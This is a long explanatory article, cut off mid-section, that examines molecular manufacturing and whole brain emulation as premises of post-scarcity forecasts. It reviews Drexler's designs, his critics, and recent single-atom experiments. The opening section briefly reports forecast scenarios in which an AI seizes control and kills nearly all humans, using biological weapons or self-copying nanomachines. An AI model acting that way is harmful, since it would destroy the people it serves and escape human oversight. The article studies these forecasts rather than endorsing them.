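# Molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading as premises of post-scarcity forecasts

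## The two premises and the forecasts that use them

Molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading are proposed technologies that appear in many forecasts of a world with advanced AI. Molecular nanotechnology would build products by placing each atom or small molecule according to a design. Mind uploading would copy a person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy keeps that person's memories and character. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory or uploaded a person. Forecasters use the two technologies to explain how a society might reach post-scarcity and how people might live in that society without the limits of a human body. Post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods and services take so little labour and material to produce that price no longer limits who can have them.

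The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, starts from a world in which superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at every kind of thinking, has arrived safely and people have governed it well. Human labour is then obsolete, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose needs human effort any more. Bostrom adds that "at technological maturity, human nature becomes entirely malleable", where technological maturity means having capabilities close to the best that are physically possible. Elsewhere Bostrom describes the powers that superintelligence would unlock as "almost magical". Such powers would need some technology to produce them, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* offers two versions. In one, a benevolent superintelligence has "uploaded everyone into a virtual universe", and in the other, "nanobots too cheap to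 meter" will build a five-hundred-storey palace on request.

Uploading also appears in dated forecasts. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows AI development to about 2030 and beyond, with two endings. In the ending where humans keep control, society must decide, among other things, whether people may "upload" their brains and "make arbitrary numbers of copies of themselves". In the other ending, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". The wealth in AI 2027 comes mainly from factories that make robots, which build more factories. A self-sufficient robot economy would at first take about a year to double. The scenario's longer-range speculation, which is closer to molecular nanotechnology, describes an economy resembling a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and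 covers the oceans in two months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives their best guess that nanotechnology is "within the range of things an artificial superintelligence could figure out". They add that the book's argument does not depend on this guess, and the book's takeover story leaves out general-purpose molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky had earlier given nanotechnology a larger role. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, examines a scenario in which an AI invents self-copying, diamond-like machines and uses them to kill humanity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies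 that AI might bring, and separately foresees enough material abundance to give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". Whether a forecast names one of these technologies therefore does not show how much it depends on that technology.

### Molecular manufacturing

The kind of nanotechnology at issue is more precisely called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. It means making products by controlling where molecules react, so that the design specifies the place of every atom. The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine moves reacting molecules into position to form or break chosen bonds.

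In ordinary chemistry, a chemist brings together vast numbers of molecules under suitable conditions and relies on their random collisions. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement compares this to making LEGO structures by shaking a bag of bricks. Living cells have more control. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order set by a genetic instruction, but each amino acid is a ready-made block of roughly ten to twenty-five atoms. Mechanosynthesis would work with individual atoms, so it could in principle make densely bonded solids such as diamond, which a ribosome cannot make directly.

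Molecular nanotechnology is usually traced to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman estimated that all the books ever written held about 10<sup>15</sup> bits of information. At 100 atoms per bit, that information would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew 100 atoms would be enough because DNA stores a bit in about 50. He also raised the possibility of arranging atoms one by one, and saw nothing in the laws of physics against it.

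According to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a page from an organisation that promotes the field, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could position molecules with atomic precision to build complex objects. In 1986 he gave the name "assembler" to microscopic devices that would use mechanosynthesis to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". His *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied the detailed calculations.

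The idea appeals to forecasters largely because assemblers could copy themselves. If each assembler can build another, *n* doublings multiply the starting number by 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement takes one hour as a conservative doubling time for machines like those Drexler described. At that rate, a single device weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would have more than a tonne of descendants after sixty hours, provided that energy and raw material held out. This potential for rapid growth is also why people fear such machines running loose. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix stressed the advantages of using a nanofactory instead. This is a fixed system, perhaps small enough for a desk, that holds many mechanosynthetic devices and joins their products into larger ones. A nanofactory could still make the parts for a second one, so production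 could grow quickly without free-roaming replicators.

### Whole brain emulation and mind uploading

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then map the brain in a process that destroys it. They preserve it chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections, and trace the neurons and their connections through the images. Finally, they build a model from this wiring, adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and test it against recordings not used in the adjustment or by connecting it to a simulated or robotic body.

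Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original system by any process, while an emulation produces them by running the same causal processes as the original. Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, so it contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

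Because the definition applies "at a chosen level of detail", a model that reproduces how neurons excite and inhibit one another but leaves out the chemistry inside each cell would count as an emulation at the level of neurons only. Nobody yet knows which level is enough. A model might also need to include hormones or the brain's non-neuronal cells, among other things. A model can also meet the definition without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by how closely a model's predictions match the biological brain.

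Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a particular person, meant to carry over that person's memories and character. Some definitions require more than others. Carboncopies, which hosts a group working on a new roadmap to brain emulation, counts consciousness, memories and personality among the functions that an emulation is meant to replicate. Zanichelli and colleagues set aside questions of consciousness and the preservation of personality. A project could therefore meet their technical standard without settling whether it had met that of Carboncopies.

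The roboticist Hans Moravec described one of the best-known versions of uploading in *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain tissue, writes a program that imitates it, lets the patient compare the program with the tissue, and then removes the tissue. It repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom edited the 2008 report, a roadmap covering the scanning, modelling and computing that an emulation would require, which the Future of Humanity Institute published after a workshop at Oxford University. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the field's goals.

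### How the two technologies are linked

Some researchers have worked on both molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, both known for design studies in molecular manufacturing, contributed to the 2008 roadmap. Some uploading proposals also rely on nanotechnology, because very small machines would make very good brain scanners. Moravec's surgeon already needed instruments fine enough to read living tissue cell by cell. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), proposed sending nanobots through the brain's capillaries to scan it from the inside. The 2008 roadmap considered nanoscale machines that would take a preserved brain apart and record the position of each molecule.

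Uploading does not depend on molecular nanotechnology. Researchers now map brain tissue with electron microscopes and software, and others are developing X-ray methods and techniques that swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve it. Nanoscale machines might make it possible to scan a living brain without killing the patient, or to record more of the molecules at each synapse, since electron microscopy captures very little of that detail. A forecast in which people upload themselves and keep their bodies may therefore depend on both technologies, while one in which robots scan the dead could require only better versions of present instruments.

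### Four separate claims

A forecast that includes either technology often asserts four things together:

1. Physics permits the technology.
2. A path of buildable steps leads to it from the tools people have now.
3. Advanced AI would make that path short.
4. The finished technology would do what the forecast needs.

Good evidence for one of these four claims may not support another, and all four are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. If each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent. A forecast without a date doesn't need the claim about AI's speed, so with the same numbers its chance is about 34 percent.

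Design calculations are evidence of what physics permits, since they work out from known forces and energies whether a proposed machine would hold together and run. Living cells are also evidence. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement points out that algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in less than a day. Algae prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that a machine can assemble diamond atom by atom. For uploading, brains show that a modest lump of matter can support a mind, but whether a computer could do the same is partly a philosophical question.

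Physics may permit an object that nobody has the tools to make. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond, which is easy to describe but very hard to synthesise. Molecular manufacturing faces this problem because building atomically precise structures takes atomically precise tools. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with proteins made by ribosomes, which could help to make smaller and stronger tools, and using those to make the next ones. Laboratory work with single atoms and designed proteins tests whether such steps exist, and brain maps and models do the same for uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working first on a roundworm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish to learn which biological details an emulation must include. When they wrote, in September 2025, no method could record individual spikes, the electrical pulses of neurons,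 from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not cease. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* traces the idea to his writings from 2009 onward. Even if the conjecture is right, it does not imply when people will obtain these capabilities. The Independent, in an article on *Deep Utopia*, puts technological maturity "years or millennia away". In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom concedes that predictions about technology are "notoriously unreliable" but rejects the view that planners should do without them.

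Forecasts for the next decade or two depend on AI closing that gap. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this because they think the remaining engineering is mostly a matter of thinking and the testing phase will be fairly short. If experiments limit the speed of progress instead, faster thinking would help much less. AI's results in science so far are evidence on this disagreement, and expert surveys and the record of earlier predictions are weaker evidence.

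Whether the technology would serve a forecast depends on the forecast's purpose. Cheap fabrication lowers the price of things a factory can make, and economists can model how far prices would fall, but it doesn't create more land in Manhattan. In AI 2027, everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable. An economy of copied workers requires uploads that can do the work, whether or not they feel anything. A forecast in which people escape death by uploading requires the copy to be conscious and to be the same person, and measuring neural activity can't settle either question by itself. In a note to the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, AI 2027 says that only a few people had actually died, but qualifies this with "Arguably", since the claim relies on robots having scanned the victims' brains.

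## Design calculations for molecular manufacturing and their critics

The argument that physics permits molecular manufacturing rests largely on Eric Drexler's work. His doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), became the basis of his book *Nanosystems* (1992). The book starts with physical principles, then covers components such as bearings, gears and motors, and then complete factories. Only the last two chapters discuss how people might start building them.

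Drexler calls his method "theoretical applied science". He wanted only to show that some machine of a given kind could work, so he left many details open and used wide safety margins to allow for what he didn't know. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) describes several of his choices. He considers a narrow range of stiff, diamond-like materials, which he calls diamondoid, at room temperature. He designs mechanical computers, even though electronic ones might perform better, because quantum effects make very small electronics hard to model. He would also rather wrongly reject a machine that works than accept one that fails.

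Analysis of this kind can show that a machine would break no known law of physics, but not that anyone knows how to build it. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review of US nanotechnology research, compares Drexler's work with two other cases of "visionary engineering analysis". One is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets, published more than fifty years before the first satellite. The other is the study of space elevators, which would use cables made of a carbon nanotube material that nobody can yet make.

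Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that one workable design is enough to prove feasibility, while a proof of impossibility has to cover every conceivable design. The logic is correct, but calculations can show that a design is workable only if they include every effect that matters, and much of the later dispute concerns effects that Drexler may have omitted or underestimated.

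### Thermal jitter

Atoms at room temperature are always moving, so a tool might shake too much to put a molecule in the right place. To estimate the shaking, treat the tool as a mass on a spring. The spring's stiffness, *k*<sub>s</sub>, is the force needed to push the tool off centre, divided by the distance it moves. Pushing the tool a distance *x* stores an energy of ½*k*<sub>s</sub>*x*². Heat gives a spring of this kind an average stored energy of ½*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Setting the two energies equal gives the typical displacement, σ:

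σ² = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*<sub>s</sub>

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore has a typical jitter of about 0.02 nanometres along each axis. A carbon–carbon bond in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, more than seven times as much.

The tool would misplace atoms in the rare moments when it strays much further than usual. The Boltzmann factor, exp(−*k*<sub>s</sub>*d*² / 2*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*), is the chance of finding the tool at a distance *d* from its target relative to the chance of finding it on target. For an offset of 0.1 nanometres, the factor is about 6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> at a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and about 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> at 20. Doubling the stiffness squares the factor, so a fairly small design change makes the tool much more reliable. If the factor were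 the same as the error rate, a tool making a million placements a second would make about six mistakes a second at the lower stiffness and about one every nine hours at the higher. The true rate also depends on where the nearest wrong bonding site is and how readily the molecule reacts there.

Thermal jitter is why the arms in Drexler's designs are short and thick. If diamond behaves as a continuous elastic solid with a stiffness modulus of 10<sup>12</sup> newtons per square metre, the value Drexler uses, a square rod one nanometre wide and ten nanometres long, fixed at one end, has a sideways stiffness at its tip of only about 0.25 newtons per metre. The tip would wander by about 0.13 nanometres, nearly the length of a bond. Widening the rod to four nanometres makes it 256 times as stiff and reduces the jitter to below 0.01 nanometres. The arm in *Nanosystems* is bulkier still, with about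 four million atoms. Cooling to 78 kelvin, a temperature at which some experimenters move single atoms, would also halve the jitter.

### Speed and the kilogram-scale factory

Small machines can repeat their motions quickly because their parts travel shorter distances. If an arm one metre long completes one motion a second, an arm a millionth as long whose tip moves at the same speed completes a million. The stress on the smaller arm is no greater, because for a given shape of motion stress depends on the material's density and the square of its speed, not on size. Drexler told the chemist Richard Smalley that shrinking a factory's moving parts by a factor of a million therefore multiplies its output per kilogram of machinery by the same factor. Their exchange of letters appears in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

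Even a million placements a second is slow for building an object large enough to hold. Rintamaki calculates that one device working at that rate would take 10<sup>18</sup> seconds, or about 30 billion years, to place 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, about 20 grams of carbon. To place them in an hour, a factory would need almost 300 trillion such devices working at once, and would then have to join their products.

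Drexler's answer is convergent assembly, in which small machines make small blocks and larger machines join them into larger blocks until the product is finished. In Freitas and Merkle's summary of the design, small organic molecules enter in solution through devices that sort and orient them. Mills, which work like tiny conveyor lines, build the molecules into blocks of up to about a thousandth of a millimetre, and robot arms then assemble the blocks. There are ten stages in all, each with larger and slower machines than the one before. If each stage joined a thousand pieces, ten stages would be enough to build a car from molecules.

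The example factory in *Nanosystems* weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour, in pieces up to about 20 centimetres across. At that rate, a factory that could make all its own parts could copy itself in about an hour. According to Rintamaki's account of the calculation, the example factory gives off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, similar to a small electric heater.

In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler puts the error rate at one in a trillion. If each operation placed one atom, a diamond block a thousandth of a millimetre on each side would have about a one in six chance of containing an error, and a kilogram of diamond would contain around 50 trillion errors. The factory and its products would therefore have to keep working with some faulty parts. Drexler provides spare components for this, but his analysis assumes that a fault makes a component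 fail quickly and obviously. Rintamaki considers this assumption a blind spot, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, because some faults in a large system could cause damage slowly and go undetected.

Rintamaki concludes that the mathematics works well enough "to be interesting", even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests. Rintamaki is most doubtful about convergent assembly, because nobody has come close to building such a system and small losses in its motors, gears and sensors could compound.

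Post-scarcity forecasts are more sensitive to large errors in some of these figures than in others. If a factory took a thousand hours (about six weeks) to copy itself, the number of factories could still grow more than 400-fold in a year. But if making a kilogram of product took about 1,100 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times as much energy as Drexler calculated, the products would no longer be cheap.

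### The debate between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He supported nanotechnology research but thought that assemblers were physically impossible. The subtitle of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gives "The simple answer is never" as the answer to how soon such robots will arrive. Finney (2001) reproduced the article's main argument in a mailing-list post. The strength of a chemical bond depends on the positions of all the atoms around it, so a machine that inserts one atom must also control the neighbouring atoms. Smalley took this to mean that the machine would need one manipulator arm for each.

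Smalley saw two obstacles. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction happens in a region about a nanometre across, and the manipulators, being made of atoms, can't all fit into it. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom being moved would bond to the manipulator, which often couldn't release it in the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the atoms in a molecule hold one another in place. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it. Chemists could also make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods and leave only the joining to machines, as ribosomes do with amino acids.

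One of Drexler's proposed reactions shows how a tool might release its load. The tool carries a pair of carbon atoms whose highly reactive end bonds to a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, breaking one of its two bonds to the pair, and pulls away to break the other. The pair stays on the workpiece because its bonds there are stronger. In principle, this solves the sticky fingers problem, although each such reaction has to work in practice.

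In his reply, Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that water would destroy. Living things make wood and bone, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler had in mind an equally selective chemistry that works without water, Smalley asked what it was, since chemists had been missing it for centuries.

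Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, as random motion does in a liquid, but would keep them apart unless they were meant to react. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. He also noted that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes using reactions in solution and chemical vapour deposition, a process that grows solids from gas.

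Smalley was unconvinced. He argued that reacting atoms have to follow a particular path through many possible arrangements, and that an arm that can push in only a few directions can't guide them along it. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Drexler had said that if a reaction failed, a designer could change the conditions or choose another product, but Smalley thought the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children" with stories of self-copying robots.

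Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water is the weakest part of his case. Vapour deposition makes diamond without water, and the National Research Council notes that even the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment. In a letter included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusions but of none willing to endorse this claim.

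The objection about the short list is much harder to dismiss. Vapour deposition grows diamond over a whole surface at once, so its success doesn't prove that a tool can add two carbon atoms at a chosen spot a trillion times without error. Only laboratory work can establish which reactions are reliable enough, and that work was still going on in 2025 and 2026. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, interviewed five specialists, and none of them suggested that the debate had settled the question of feasibility.

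### The objections of Jones and Moriarty

Two physicists at British universities, Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, examined the designs more closely. Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2006) lists specific weaknesses and proposes research that could test each one. Jones accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells are full of them. In *The future of nanotechnology*, an article for Physics World, he calls cell biology Drexler's most compelling argument. But he doubts the approach of building hard, dry machines modelled on mechanical engineering, and in a 2014 conversation with Open Philanthropy he thought it unlikely that they could outperform organisms at tasks organisms already perform.

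The surface atoms in Drexler's machine parts might rearrange themselves. An atom inside a diamond has four neighbours, but an atom on a freshly cut surface has fewer. Surface atoms often shift and bond to one another to compensate, which physicists call reconstruction. Drexler's parts are so small that they consist largely of surface, and many contain strained bonds. His supporters had designed them with software that treats a structure as stable if each atom has the right number of bonds and none is bent too far. Jones points to evidence that some small diamond clusters rearrange to form a coating similar to graphite. A gear whose teeth changed shape like this might no longer turn. The design might still be usable if a large enough energy barrier prevented the rearrangement, but someone would have to calculate that barrier.

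The usual reply is that covering the diamond with hydrogen gives the surface atoms the neighbours they lack. Jones accepts much of this. In his blog post *Quotations for the week*, he calls hydrogen-covered diamond "by far the best candidate" for mechanosynthesis because it doesn't reconstruct. But the hydrogen adds work, because a machine must strip it from a site before building there and may need to replace it afterwards. Relying on hydrogen also restricts the choice of materials. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials, though Drexler's own designs also use a limited range.

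Jones agrees with Drexler's method for calculating thermal motion, but *Nanosystems* applies it to an actual design only once, to show that the tip of an arm wanders by less than the width of an atom. A working machine has many moving parts that must stay aligned, and its supports shake as well. Drexler's supporters were running computer simulations that held parts of each machine perfectly still, so Jones asked for simulations in which everything moves. One reader of his post offered to try designing a mechanical clock in simulation, to see whether its hands would keep a steady ratio or the clock would shake apart.

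Friction matters more as machines shrink, because they have more surface for their volume, and the parts of microscopic silicon machines often stick. Drexler's supporters expect atomically smooth, perfectly clean surfaces to avoid this. Jones concedes that clean diamond slides very easily, especially when the two crystal surfaces don't line up. But where he could compare Drexler's friction estimates with detailed simulations from 1992, the estimates were "much too low". Moving parts lose energy as heat because their motion makes the surrounding atoms vibrate. In a machine as densely packed as Drexler's, even low friction could raise the temperature enough to make unstable surfaces rearrange.

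Later work gave this objection some support. Rintamaki reports that researchers studying mechanical computers of Drexler's type found more sources of friction than Drexler had allowed for. Mark Friedenbach, whose comments Rintamaki includes in the review, replies that these losses wouldn't apply to the motors and gearboxes in the factory. Rintamaki answers that friction in such machines is still too poorly understood to say. Jones separately objected to the motor, which exists only in outline. It relies on electrons jumping across a tiny gap, and the current changes exponentially with the width of the gap, so the motor would need very exact positioning despite the jitter.

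A stray molecule of water or oxygen could contaminate the factory by reacting with an exposed tool and ruining it, so the inside must be an extremely clean vacuum. Yet raw materials must still enter and products must leave. Drexler sketched a mill that would pick out the right molecules, and cited the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that it could work. Jones objects that those pumps depend on flexibility and that they make errors. A calcium pump needs only to favor calcium over sodium, whereas the factory's intake would have to keep out water and oxygen almost perfectly.

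*Nanosystems* deals with this by placing sorters in series. If each stage let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, and the stages failed independently, five in a row would let through one in 10<sup>15</sup>. A commenter on Jones's post suggested purifying the raw materials by conventional means before they enter. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither provides the complete atomic design Jones asked for, of a rigid valve that admits one chosen molecule and excludes the others.

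**Supporters had no worked-out path.** Jones found that they disagreed about how to begin. Robert Freitas wanted to build diamond parts directly with scanning probe microscopes, instruments that feel or move atoms with a very sharp tip. Moriarty criticised one such proposal in a long correspondence with Chris Phoenix, a supporter of molecular manufacturing. Among other things, he doubted that the diamond tool tip would grow into the pyramid shape the plan required. Phoenix thought that if one narrow method failed, researchers could try another.

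Drexler preferred to start with soft molecules in water. His letters to Smalley describe using self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in solution, using those to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then building machines with greater control. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* works out stages by reasoning backwards from the final factory to simpler systems. Jones couldn't see how the change from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones would happen, since the two need incompatible surroundings and follow different design principles. Drexler's stages outline a route, with the least detail on the step Jones questioned.

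Jones repeated several of his objections in an article for IEEE Spectrum in 2008. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that these were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones responded in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that this is a matter of opinion until the show has started. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which works towards diamond-based molecular manufacturing, had been compiling its own list of technical problems since 2001 and added Jones's and Moriarty's concerns to it. In this it was more candid than the Foresight Institute, whose page on feasibility states that "no flaws in this analysis have been suggested", although Jones's comparison of the friction estimates suggests a fairly specific one.

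### The National Research Council review of 2006

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to determine whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules come together by random motion and settle into stable structures, as water molecules do when water freezes. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and then widened its question to include the kind of factory Drexler had proposed.

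It concluded that self-assembly could make materials and moderately complex devices, but that self-assembly alone had limits. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fault rises with the number of parts. If each part had a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, an object with 1,000 parts would come out right about 90 percent of the time, and one with 100,000 parts almost never. Complex products would need further control over the process, which Drexler's machines are meant to provide.

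The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, and Open Philanthropy notes that it identified no specific technical errors in his calculations. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at the scale of single atoms. Researchers had already removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and placed single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The committee estimated that chip manufacturers would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if they kept halving their smallest features roughly every five years, but it warned that nobody could predict whether the trend would last.

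But the review did not accept the calculations as a forecast of what factories would achieve. It said that the range of chemical reactions such systems could carry out, and their error rates, speed and energy efficiency, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It therefore concluded that the complexity and perfection of the products could not be predicted with confidence, and neither could the best research path to systems that would greatly outperform living things. The factory's hourly output, heat, error rate and range of products all depend on these quantities. The review can therefore support forecasts that require only some form of atomically precise manufacturing, but not those that require cheap production of nearly everything.

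A Royal Society report was more dismissive and found "no evidence" in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy points out that the report gave the subject only two pages and seems to address the small, free-moving assemblers of Drexler's earlier writing, so its criticism may not apply to nanofactories.

The National Research Council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theoretical models. It asked scientists to define the first experimental steps that mattered most to the long-term goal, and to plan "proof-of-principle" studies that would be useful in their own right. It also asked them to look for promising directions that biochemists were not already pursuing.

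IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes Moriarty's complaint that nobody had yet pulled a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, which he considered the most basic operation in the scheme. When no one else seemed ready to try, he proposed running the experiments himself, and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the proposal.

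## Laboratory experiments that build with single atoms and molecules

Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham has studied the forces between probes and surfaces for two decades. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of that work, which includes making and breaking single chemical bonds and building metal clusters one atom at a time. But the experiments closest to Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. In 2025 and 2026 its researchers removed chosen atoms from silicon and added pairs of carbon atoms at specific sites. They used specially designed molecules as tools and drove the reactions by mechanical motion alone.

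*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of the field to 1990, when Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM positioned xenon atoms on nickel with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). The xenon atoms only rested on the metal, but by the mid-1990s other researchers were breaking chemical bonds, using electrons from an STM tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pulled a chosen silicon atom out of a surface, and put an atom back into such a gap, by pressing gently with a tip and applying no voltage. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues drew patterns by swapping atoms between a tip and a surface. Researchers could therefore move strongly bonded atoms with mechanical force long before CBN's experiments, but nobody had used it to build a carbon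 structure step by step.

CBN's programme has close ties to the older theoretical work. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle co-authored the programme's three main papers. Another co-author, Damian Allis, joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to the biography on his blog, in Somewhereville's *Free Astronomy Magazine* (2026). According to an earlier post, Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), this small group of researchers published its last paper on diamond mechanosynthesis in 2011 and then filed patent applications instead. The Canadian government has helped pay for the experiments.

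### Inverted-mode STM

An ordinary STM holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre or less from a surface and applies a voltage between them. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling. The current falls roughly tenfold for each extra tenth of a nanometre, so the instrument can trace the surface atom by atom. The last few atoms of the tip strongly affect the result, and Alonso Perez and colleagues call the probe an "active participant rather than passive observer". Experimenters seldom know how those atoms are arranged, partly because they often shape a tip by touching it to the surface. When they don't know which atoms are at the end of a tip, they can't expect it to carry out the same reaction twice.

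Inverted-mode STM puts the sharp points on the sample instead of the probe. The probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Barrera and colleagues heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which blunts the point into a clean, flat terrace of silicon atoms tens of nanometres across. Opposite the probe is a flat piece of silicon with molecules scattered over it. Each upright molecule acts as a very fine tip, so when the probe passes over it, the microscope records an image of the probe's flat end. Moving to another molecule provides a new tip that can examine the same atoms straight away. The researchers build on the flat end of the probe by adding and removing atoms there.

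The main tool molecule has a small, rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top. Three flexible legs attach the cage to the silicon. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair to protect it. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but these rarely give clear images, so the researchers can avoid them. The equipment works in an extremely good vacuum at about 4 kelvin.

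To place two carbon atoms, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, start with a build site covered in hydrogen and follow these steps:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to form new bonds.
2. They move the tool away from this spot and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, which exposes the reactive end of the carbon pair.
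3. They line the tool up with the gap between the two bare silicon atoms, set the voltage to zero and switch off the control that normally keeps the distance steady.
4. They bring the surfaces together, draw them apart and take an image. They repeat this, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) closer each time, until the image changes. A change means that different atoms are now at the end of the tool.
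5. They move to a fresh molecule, with its iodine cap still on, and use it to image what they have built.

The 50-picometre increment is less than half the length of the carbon pair. With no voltage there is no current, so the motion must supply any energy the reaction needs to start. According to the team's simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms as the surfaces approach. As they separate, the stretched molecule breaks between the germanium and the carbon. The free end of the carbon pair then swings over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

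Calculations did not clearly predict which bond would break. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond, a difference of about 1 percent, but in the experiments the slightly stronger germanium–carbon bond was the one that usually broke. The first bond to the workpiece therefore lacked the calculated advantage that Drexler's proposed tool relies on, and only the experiment showed that the transfer was reliable.

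### Removing hydrogen

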